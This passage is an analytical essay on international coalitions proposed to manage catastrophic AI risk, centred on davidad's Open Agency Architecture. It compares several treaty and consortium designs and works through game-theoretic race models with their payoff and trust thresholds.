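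The programme ends in late 2027. Davidad handed the directorship to Ammann in 2026 and became a technical adviser. When he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in July, a thesis of several hundred pages on the mathematics of world-models was due in September, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027. In the meantime, people had nothing to try. This part of the plan was limited more by a lack of mathematical theory than by a lack of AI ability. Kolly and Segerie already thought in 2023 that the common mathematical language was the main bottleneck.

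### Davidad's change of mind

In the same interview, davidad gave up the political premise of OAA. He said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe method and that international coordination would then make every developer with enough computing power follow it, or something equivalent. "I don't think that's feasible anymore," he said, though he still thinks the method is technically feasible.

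In 2022, Davidad predicted that the work would take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told him that thirty to sixty was more likely. Davidad now concedes the sceptics' objection about timing almost completely. He says that even his own forecast, which runs from 2027 to 2032, is "kind of too late", because the method would have had to be ready by 2026 to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

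His other reasons were not in the 2023 post. One comes from a Reuters report, published at the end of 2025, about a large Chinese effort to do without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Davidad thinks this effort ruins the case for a joint slowdown even if it fails, because China's leaders have good enough reason to believe it will succeed. A government that expects to have its own chip supply presumably has less to fear from staying outside an agreement.

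He also thinks that ordinary methods of making AI behave well are working better than he expected. Governments and companies therefore worry less that their own systems will turn against them, and more that a rival will secretly break the agreement. In 2023 he expected fear of the race to spread among decision-makers until they were willing to join. By his account, that fear has been shrinking since about 2024, and his own estimate of the chance of doom has fallen below 5%.

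Some of the sceptics thought the tax would be too high for a world in real danger, whereas davidad thinks the danger now looks too small for anyone to accept the tax. If he has misjudged how well alignment is going, the coalition is no less necessary than before, but it is less likely to form.

He still hopes for a coalition, but now one made up mainly of well-behaved AI systems, which would use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and defend people against rogue AI. He also still thinks the United States and China could agree to limit misuse. They could stop releasing their most advanced models for anyone to download and offer them only through services that block dangerous requests. Both countries could sign such an agreement and keep racing, militarily and economically.

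Diplomacy in 2026 mostly fits his distinction. Neither the American-Chinese talks in November nor Amodei's proposals to the UN Security Council would stop the race, and neither includes OAA or a plan to build a system jointly. The talks apparently did not even produce the limit on publishing models that davidad considers feasible.

One piece of counterevidence is Altman's statement to the Security Council that AI companies have slowed down unilaterally before. If they have, they are sometimes willing to accept the losses a pause brings. But a company that slows down alone can choose when to do so and when to resume, while Kolly and Segerie's halt would bind all the major laboratories for a year or more. The White House has also rejected the idea that worries about control justify a pause. President Trump's fear of falling behind China resembles the reasoning that davidad now attributes to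 governments in general.

Davidad allows that a big warning shot could change this if it came from something "genuinely different from misuse", though he thinks it unlikely. Even then, the coalition would not have its tools before the end of 2027, so its members would have to stop first and wait for the mathematics.

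## Other coalitions proposed for the same danger

Davidad's coalition would end the race by building one AI system together. Others who fear the same catastrophe have proposed coalitions that would forbid such a system, build it under different rules, or grow without a founding agreement. The proposals also differ in who joins, who decides, and what happens to outsiders.

### A coalition that forbids

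Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to ban superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for this. The researchers define superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They reject proposals for a joint international project because they think the science of making AI safe is too immature for any developer, including an international one, to build superintelligence safely.

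The United States and China would found the coalition, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the halt has to cover everyone.

The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members would have to report and monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP and could not carry out one above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train a successor on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Members would also move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into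 facilities open to inspectors.

These limits would soon fail if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third each year. After three years a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much, so the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip to give the same protection. Members would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. That goes much further than the halt on larger models that Kolly and Segerie thought the OAA would need.

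MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty governed by an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consent and at first includes only the United States and China. A technical body would run the inspections and update the limits, subject to the council's veto. Any training run large enough to need monitoring would also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The two founders could therefore block each other, but most other members would have no veto over the rules they had to follow. Scher and colleagues accept this because a small council can change the rules quickly.

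Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility by cyber or military means. A member would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

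MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies to explain why rivals would sign it. The Western powers fought beside the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. It argues that a government that saw superintelligence as an equally serious threat would make large sacrifices to stop it. MIRI also argues that members would have to make superintelligence impossible to build rather than rely on deterrence, because some powerful people want it so much that no threat would stop them.

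The halt might have to last for decades, but the longest of the seven alliances MIRI cites lasted ten years and three lasted about two. Germany and Japan were also attacking the allies, whereas superintelligence would come out of the members' own laboratories. A leader who doubts the danger would therefore see only a valuable project he has to give up. MIRI concedes that the threat is not external in the usual sense but hopes it will become clearer in time.

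MIRI also does not expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits they can verify. The incident channel that Bessent described in 2026 would fit early in this sequence.

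### A coalition that builds behind a ban

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes making a multinational consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The paper suggests banning all other training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure MIRI's researchers later chose for their own ban. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to enforce the ban. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would not be affected.

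Inside the facility, researchers would start from models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. They would try to match existing abilities with provable safety before moving on to more capable systems. If a proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. This is close to davidad's method, and Hausenloy and colleagues mention the open agency model in a footnote as one of several safer designs that could not compete with ordinary ones. Their ban is meant to address this alignment tax by preventing anyone from using faster, less safe methods.

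The United States and China might champion the consortium, and any country could join, but very few people would see the research. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate groups on computers cut off from the internet, and face prison for leaks. They might work in a neutral country such as Singapore. Most members would join because the ban made them safer and gave them a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. The profits from general-purpose systems would be harder to divide, and they propose dividing them "equitably" but give no formula. Non-members would get neither the results nor the profits, and export controls would keep AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines from them.

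Hausenloy and colleagues do not name a governing body or voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal and promises democratic oversight. Development would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. The paper does not specify which leaders would make that judgment or what would happen if they disagreed, details a government would want to know.

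International organisations have divided votes among their members in quite different ways. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote. Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s, allocated votes in proportion to investment, so the United States began with a majority. The leading AI power would probably find Intelsat's rule easier to accept, but the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network.

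Neither organisation needed a worldwide ban like MAGIC's. CERN has the largest collider because nobody else wants to pay for another, but many companies will pay for AI. Brookings reports that five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Without a ban, a "CERN for AI" would have to compete with other laboratories, and would probably be behind them if it were more careful.

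### Coalitions begun by countries that do not lead

MIRI's treaty needs both the United States and China from the start, and MAGIC would have little effect without them. Some people would rather begin with the middle powers, countries such as Canada, France, India and Japan that have economic weight but are far behind in AI. According to ECFR's *Capability club*, the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries combined released 13. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an alliance of middle powers, and proposals for what it should do about AI soon followed. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Bengio and researchers from French and Canadian institutes, had already published a blueprint for developing AI multinationally.

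At a minimum, these countries might ask for information about the most capable models, which are often ones that companies have not released. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) argues that Canada and the EU should jointly demand visibility into these models. She also worries that the US government now defines "super intelligence" to cover the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", so the term can no longer mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. MIRI's treaty would partly avoid this problem, because inspectors can measure computation without deciding what to call the resulting system.

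Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept safety tests and independent audits, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous system in secret, but it might encourage companies that want to sell abroad to adopt better safety practices.

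ECFR proposes that the EU lead a club whose members share the cost of building frontier AI, so that neither superpower could threaten to cut off their access to it. The club is meant to prevent dependence more than extinction, and it would add a competitor without slowing the others. It may also be too small to compete, since Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers could come close to American spending.

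Other plans rely on coercion. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations worried about extinction, have designed an agreement that would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% each of the world's economy and population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict trade with countries that kept developing dangerous AI and jointly raise the penalties, up to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

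The most ambitious European plan would put most of the computing power used for frontier AI under an international organisation modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. France, West Germany and four neighbours created that community after the Second World War by pooling industries they might otherwise have used to fight one another. They took a little over two years to go from proposal to working institutions, much less than the space station's partners took, though all six states were already on the same side in the Cold War. A few European countries could start the AI organisation, and any state could join. A strong executive would run it, but perhaps 30% of the members could switch off a project they thought dangerous. This reverses MIRI's voting rule, under which a single founder can prevent the council from acting.

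The European plan also depends on threats. France and Britain would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which AI projects they would treat as a danger to their survival. If others ignored the warning, the two countries could move from trade restrictions to sabotage and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The plan's author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm.

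All of these plans assume that the United States would respond to pressure. Leicht disputes this in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, because he sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for admitting what their goal would require, which in his reading includes threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. The United States could also respond to a coalition by offering its members separate deals, and the first to accept would do better than those that held out.

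Experience so far mostly supports Leicht. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic for the first time did not give Britain's AI safety institute access to its latest model, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026). A policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* thought that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and concluded that the middle powers needed to build a coalition first so that people would listen. They do have things to bargain with, including Canada's minerals and ASML's chipmaking machines, which The National mentions. But carrying out a threat to stop selling those machines would mean giving up one of Europe's most successful exports, and the threat works only while nobody else can make them.

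### A coalition of democracies that wins first

Amodei proposed almost the opposite approach in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies, which he calls an entente, would secure the supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to become militarily superior and would share the benefits of AI with a growing circle of countries that supported them, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Eventually even their rivals would be better off accepting a share of the benefits than competing.

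Amodei argues that AI could make autocrats' propaganda and surveillance far more effective, so he does not expect democracy to win by default. An agreement that included every power from the beginning would give autocratic governments a share in controlling the technology, whereas an entente could set the terms of control before they had a share. An entente also requires less of its founders than the OAA does, because they can begin with policies such as export controls and do not have to trust China.

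The essay contains no voting rule for the democracies. In practice the United States would have most of the power, since Forethought expects superintelligence to come from American companies in American data centres under American law. It advises allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use the fact that the United States needs them to beat China. They have that leverage only while the race is undecided, so they would have to obtain binding promises early. At the 2026 G7 summit the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, according to BetaKit. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, so the same prime minister may end up in both kinds of coalition.

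Scher and colleagues count Amodei's essay among the proposals to "race ahead while slowing opponents", which they reject because winning does not help if the winner cannot control what it has built. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race defeats itself. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if both assumptions are true, the state about to lose has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. The paper also argues that the race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy, which the entente is supposed to protect.

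If the democracies' lead over China is about six months, as MIRI's researchers estimate, they would have that long to slow down and make their systems safe before China caught up. Kolly and Segerie thought the OAA would need at least a year. A longer lead would leave more time for safety, but also give China a stronger motive for sabotage and the democracies less reason to offer generous terms.

By davidad's test, the entente is a strong Pareto improvement for China only if China's leaders expect to lose anyway. If davidad is right that they are confident that China can make its own chips, they don't expect to lose and so wouldn't accept. Amodei now proposes more than an entente, since his suggestions to the Security Council in 2026 included agreements that China could sign.

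### Growth without a founding treaty

The post *Gaia Network* describes an attempt to reach the OAA's goals without first assembling a coalition. The network's designers share davidad's view that people should negotiate over outcomes described in a common model of the world, but they doubt that governments could build such a model in one large project. They think CERN's way of organising scientists would probably break down at a thousand times the size. They also object that davidad does not explain who would be legally responsible for the systems that carry out the plan, or whether the result would be a planned economy.

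The network would grow like the web. Anyone could publish a model of something they know well, such as a farm or a disease, and connect it to live data. Several models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose the one that predicted best. To compare models, the network would score each one by its variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is what a person has observed, s is the hidden state of what they are modelling, q is their current belief about s, p is the model, and E_q is the average over q. The free energy F is low when the model explains the observations and the belief stays close to what the model implied before them. The designers want to use reductions in free energy as a common unit for pricing knowledge, so that people earn something by correcting errors.

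Users could join the network one at a time for ordinary business reasons, and a farmer or a bank would benefit even if governments never signed an agreement. The designers built a prototype for land use and agriculture in 2023. They also think the network could improve safety before it is complete, because a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources unnoticed if much of the economy ran through it. Regulators could work through the network with powers they already have, for instance by telling banks to change how they model risk.

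The designers offer only what they call a heuristic argument that the network would converge on the truth. Users would correct mistakes as new observations came in, and because the network keeps its whole history, they could undo the damage done by bad models. That is plausible for crop yields, where a bad forecast ruins one harvest, but much less convincing for an irrecoverable catastrophe, since nobody would be left to correct the model. A shared measure of prediction also doesn't settle disputes over goals, because two governments could agree about what a policy would do and still want opposite things from it. Nothing in the network would stop a laboratory outside it from training whatever it liked.

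### How the designs compare

| | Who joins | What members build or forbid | Who decides | How they treat outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAA | Enough states and laboratories for the plan to take effect | Build one verified system | A solver picks a compromise policy, then stakeholders vote on deployment | May count them as stakeholders |
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China, then everyone else | Forbid large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Two founders by consensus | Deny them AI chips; sanction or attack dangerous projects |
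| MAGIC | Any state, ideally including both superpowers | Build advanced AI in one facility and forbid it elsewhere | Not specified | Deny them chips and a share of the benefits |
| Middle-power coalitions | Willing states outside the two superpowers, which may join later | Varies from safety tests to joint development or a ban | Varies; in one plan a minority can halt projects | Press them through trade and, in some plans, threats of force |
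| Entente | Democracies, then countries that accept their terms | Build powerful AI first and slow down rivals | Not specified; probably the United States in practice | Offer benefits in return for support, backed by military superiority |
| Gaia Network | Anyone with a useful model | Build a network of competing models | Users, firms and existing regulators | Leave them alone |

The OAA is the only one of these designs in which members would bargain over the goals of a single verified system as well as over limits on AI. MIRI's treaty would require governments to agree only on prohibitions. MAGIC's members would join before anyone had decided the purpose of its most powerful systems, and the leaders of an entente would decide that purpose mostly by winning. Davidad wants governments to agree on the system's goals before anyone switches it on. This gives them more to argue about, and talks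 over goals could fail where talks over training limits would have succeeded.

The OAA may need one of the other coalitions as well. It probably requires a halt, which somebody would have to negotiate and enforce, and davidad's architecture has no component for doing so. MIRI's treaty is devoted almost entirely to that task. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their restrictions is a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor, and a verified system built by a coalition might qualify.

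## Whether joining is each party's best choice

A government that wanted the OAA to succeed might still refuse to join if it expected its rivals to refuse. In Appendix B of his programme thesis (ARIA, 2024), Davidad uses a small game-theoretic model of this problem to argue that a successful research programme would make cooperation a rational choice.

### The game in Appendix B

Two players (states or laboratories) each choose one of two strategies. A player who chooses "safe design" uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over, while a player who chooses "mainstream" accepts no such limit. One player wins the race, and the winning system either works as intended or causes an accident that ruins both players. Payoffs run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning with a mainstream system that works as intended.

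| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if a safe design wins | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident if a mainstream system wins | 50% |
| Chance that a safe builder beats a mainstream rival | 5% |
| Each player's chance of winning if both choose the same strategy | 50% |
| What the loser keeps if a mainstream system wins without an accident | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser keeps if a safe design wins | at least 99% of the winner's value |
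| How long the restrictions last (T) | 10 years |
| What safe AI earns in those years (α₀) | 16.9% of what unconstrained AI would earn |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

Davidad assumed these numbers rather than measuring them. He set the accident risk at 50% to express ignorance, arguing in a footnote that even odds are the least confident belief anyone can hold about two outcomes. For the discount rate, he used the US federal funds rate at the time, which he took as a guide to how large investors value future money.

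The next step is to work out α, the share of mainstream AI's value that a safe design keeps. A safe builder loses money only during the first T years, and the model discounts later years by a factor γ = 1/1.0533 for each year that passes:

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

With T = 10, γ^T is 0.595, so the first ten years account for 40.5% of all discounted value and the years after that for 59.5%. The safe builder gets 16.9% of the value in the first ten years and all of it afterwards, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

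A player's expected payoff in each of the four cases follows, using 0.663 for the safe winner and 0.657 for the safe loser:

- Both choose safe design: 0.994 × (½ × 0.663 + ½ × 0.657) ≈ 0.66.
- The player chooses safe design and the rival mainstream: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08.
- The player chooses mainstream and the rival safe design: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51.
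- Both choose mainstream: 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The player does better by matching the rival, whether the rival builds safely (0.66 for building safely against 0.51 for racing) or races (0.28 for racing against 0.08 for building safely). Mutual safety and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual safety to mutual racing.

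Other researchers rank the outcomes in the same order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that states face a stag hunt if cooperation is feasible and racing is dangerous even for the winner. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

### How much trust joining requires

ARIA published the payoffs but not the thresholds that follow from them. The thresholds below are new arithmetic on the unrounded payoffs.

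Let q be the probability that the rival will build safely. Joining is the better choice if

0.656q + 0.080(1 − q) > 0.508q + 0.275(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 57%. At even odds, building safely is worth 0.37 and racing 0.39, so a player in real doubt should race. Both players prefer mutual safety, but mutual racing is the safer bet because a player who trusts the wrong rival loses more than one who misses a chance to cooperate.

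A coalition of six makes this harder. Suppose any one of the other five parties can spoil the result by racing, and their decisions are independent. Each must then be about 89% likely to cooperate, because 0.89⁵ is roughly 0.57. This calculation keeps the two-player payoffs, but if all six raced, each would win only one time in six. A general race would then be worth 0.125 instead of 0.275, and would be easier to give up.

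The default case is what davidad thought would be true after a successful programme. He expected governments to believe there would be 13 years of restrictions at 6% of unconstrained profit and to act on that belief, which lowers α to 0.54. The game is still a stag hunt, but only just, and each party would need to be 87% sure that a single rival would join before joining itself.

| Assumptions | Trust needed in one rival | Trust needed in each of five |
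|---|---|---|
| Appendix B defaults | 57% | 89% |
| 13 years of restrictions at 6% of unconstrained profit | 87% | 97% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 32% | 79% |
| Loser to a mainstream rival keeps 50% | 41% | 84% |
| Loser to a safe design keeps 75% | 72% | 94% |

Each row after the first changes only the assumption it names. The second row is discouraging for the theory behind the programme. On Dalrymple's own numbers, a scientific consensus on the method would create a cooperative equilibrium, but the players could easily remain in the non-cooperative one, because a government can know that an agreement would hold if everyone joined without knowing that everyone will join.

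### How dangerous racing has to be

If the players believed that mainstream AI had less than about a 34% chance of causing an accident, the default game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be each player's best choice even against a rival certain to cooperate. If they believed the chance was above about 93%, each would build safely whatever the rival did. In the 13-year, 6% scenario, the lower threshold rises to 47%, just below the 50% risk that davidad assumes.

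The 34% threshold depends heavily on the model's penalty for delay. Accidents score 0, so an α of 0.66 makes a safe design worth the same as a gamble with a 66% chance of the best outcome and a 34% chance of catastrophe. In the model, ten years of reduced profit are therefore about as bad as a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for everybody. An investor who discounts all future value at 5.33% might accept that comparison, but a government that cared about its citizens' survival probably wouldn't.

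Davidad also considers a rate of 1%, meant for decisions about the distant future. At that rate, α rises to 0.92 and the threshold falls to about 9%. If a government thought the delay only as bad as a 2% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be about 3%. This is probably the best reply to the objection that the OAA requires too great a sacrifice, because most of the sacrifice in Appendix B comes from treating lost profits and lost lives as the same kind of loss. Even so, davidad's recent estimate of the chance of doom is below 5%, which is under the 9% threshold, though the overall chance of doom isn't quite the same as the risk from an unrestricted race.

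*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. In Appendix B, that figure produces a prisoner's dilemma at the default discount rate. At a discount rate of 1% it produces a stag hunt, in which each player must be 85% sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating is its own best choice. The paper also allows the harm from catastrophe to be much larger than anything a state could gain by winning, which can make a moratorium the rational choice for both sides in its model. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

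RAND researchers have reached both kinds of result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) accounts for profits earned along the way and for beliefs about costs and timelines. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including cumulative existential risks in the analysis, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

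Appendix B leaves out the possibility that a state cares more about being stronger than its rival than about being rich or safe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this with a security payoff equal to a state's own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. It predicts a prisoner's dilemma because a pause weakens a state's relative position immediately, while misalignment is a future danger. Rivalry can be added to davidad's game in the same way, by subtracting ψ times the rival's payoff from each player's own. The game then stops being a stag hunt once ψ exceeds about 0.26, which means that a state that values its rival's loss at a little over a quarter of an equal gain for itself would race even if it were certain that the rival would cooperate.

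### Whether the winner would share

The argument for the coalition depends mostly on the assumption that the loser keeps 99% of the winner's value. Davidad derives this assumption from his definition of a safe design as multilateralist, not from evidence.

At the default settings, cooperation stops being an equilibrium if the loser keeps less than about 49%. Sharing can therefore be far from perfect, but the trust that players need rises as the loser keeps less, and is already 72% if the loser keeps three-quarters. These calculations assume that the value the loser doesn't keep goes to no one. If it went to the winner instead, two evenly matched players could accept an uneven split because each would be equally likely to win, but a player that expected to lose would have more reason to object.

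*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) supports the idea that sharing calms a race. Its model includes a share S for the follower, the party that does not deploy first. Being first pays more than being second only when the value of the technology exceeds

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the leader's fixed cost and π is the chance that safety research has succeeded. With no sharing, this threshold is I/π. It doubles if the follower gets a quarter of the total and grows without limit as S approaches one half. Davidad's 99% corresponds to S ≈ 0.4975, which makes the threshold about 199 times as high as with no sharing. The paper also warns that cooperation can increase the expected damage if it makes development faster and nobody charges the parties for the extra risk.

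This depends on the parties believing the promise before they give up the race. A winner with a far more powerful AI might have little reason to keep the promise. The OAA offers some protection, because members could write their shares into the specification and check a proof that the chosen policy delivers them. But the proof applies only to that policy, and whoever held the computers could still switch it off and train another.

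Members could make cheating harder by dividing control of the hardware. If the system ran only on computers in several countries, and each country could shut down its part, no member could easily take it over. A short time limit on the policy would also help, because a member that did not receive its share could refuse to renew the policy. It would lose that leverage after voting for deployment if the policy lasted several decades. But frequent renewal would also let one member block renewal to demand a larger share, even while the system was preventing a catastrophe.

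Secrecy makes the promise harder to believe. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning research kept secret because the results would also make AI easier to misuse. The losing party would therefore receive benefits from a technology it was not allowed to hold, and would depend on others to keep supplying them. The space station's partners had better security because they controlled their own parts of it. A coalition might offer similar security by giving members, early in the project, assets they could keep, such as power plants, medicines and data centres. Members would then lose less if the arrangement collapsed.

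### When one party is ahead

Davidad assumes that the players are equally likely to win a race, but the American and Chinese governments may not be. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both chose mainstream. That race would be worth 0.41 to the leader and 0.14 to the laggard. With the other assumptions unchanged, the leader, whose cooperation matters most, must be about 69% sure that its rival will join before doing so itself, while the laggard needs to be only about 29% sure.

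Roussel and colleagues describe a case, which they call "Subversion", where the roles are reversed. The leader is far enough ahead to pause and still have a good chance of winning, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Appendix B rules this out by giving every safe builder only a 5% chance against a racer, however large its lead. If the leader's chance were 60%, it would build safely whatever the laggard did. The laggard would then join only if it expected to keep more than about 52% of the winner's value. So a credible promise to share could prevent Subversion, but without one, the leader's restraint could give the laggard an opportunity to overtake.

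Roussel and colleagues also find that rivalry is worst when the two states are nearly equal, because sacrificing a little safety might then decide the race. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since neither side can be confident of winning.

### What the parties know about each other

Players in Appendix B know all the payoffs, and none can secretly race while claiming to have chosen safe design. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how information changes a race. In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster then occurs with probability 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity, e, measures how bad another team's success is for a team, from 0 (it doesn't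 mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) whenever μ is less than en, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. In Davidad's account, the loser keeps 10% of the value of a mainstream win, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.9. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is then 44% for two teams and 81% for six. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk for two teams falls to zero. Merging teams and reducing enmity both lower the risk, and the OAA would involve trying to do both.

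But this race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge raises the risk from 44% to 63%, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. This looks like a problem for a coalition whose members would share models and inspect one another's work.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond when the other speeds up. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one can secretly speed up and build a lead before the other notices. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and a firm promises to keep to that pace but secretly races for a year. It gains a lead equal to half a year of development at full speed, and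 keeps it even if the other firm then races too. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if each would notice the other's cheating soon enough.

The two results are compatible because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once and cannot adjust them in response to the others, so they can use information only to judge how close the competition is. When parties can react to each other, they can also use it to catch cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay, and a coalition would probably need something similar for projects outside the joint programme.

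### Playing more than once

The possibility of a response also changes which choice is rational. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of AI development, a the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and b the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, h, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as damaging as it is in the model.

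Two equal firms that have kept pace with safety research cannot sustain permanent restraint if h is below (1 − g)(a − b). If h is between that value and (1 − g)a, both racing and restraint are equilibria. If h is above (1 − g)a, restraint is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of the maximum speed of development (g = 0.9), they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research can therefore make cooperation possible even when AI is less dangerous. More patient firms are also more likely to cooperate, as in Appendix B.

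Between the boundaries, repeated play has the same weakness as the stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where h is 0.9, a firm slightly ahead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing immediately, but 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to stop the firm from slowing first. If its rival would also slow down after catching up, both could slow down permanently. But when safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

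In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can enforce restraint by threatening to race forever after any violation. The threat works because a disaster ends both firms' profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would cooperate more easily if they also cared about harm to society. Both firms in the model keep earning money until a disaster, however far apart they are in the race. The threat would work less well against a party that expected to gain decisive power, because a party that had lost the race could no longer punish the winner.

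### Treaties and free riders

Both strategies in Appendix B are for parties that build advanced AI. Many governments will neither race nor help pay for a safe system, but they would still be safer if other countries ended the acute risk period. Economists call benefiting without contributing free-riding, and have studied it mainly in environmental treaties.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can make countries keep an environmental treaty, so each country must prefer staying in to leaving. He finds that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

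Suppose there are 200 countries, and each can spend 1 on an effort that gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.4. If three countries cooperate, each gains 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing and would stop, so nobody leaves. If a fourth joined, each member would gain 0.6, but any member could gain 1.2 by leaving while the other three carried on. The stable coalition therefore has three members, although every country would gain 79 if all 200 took part.

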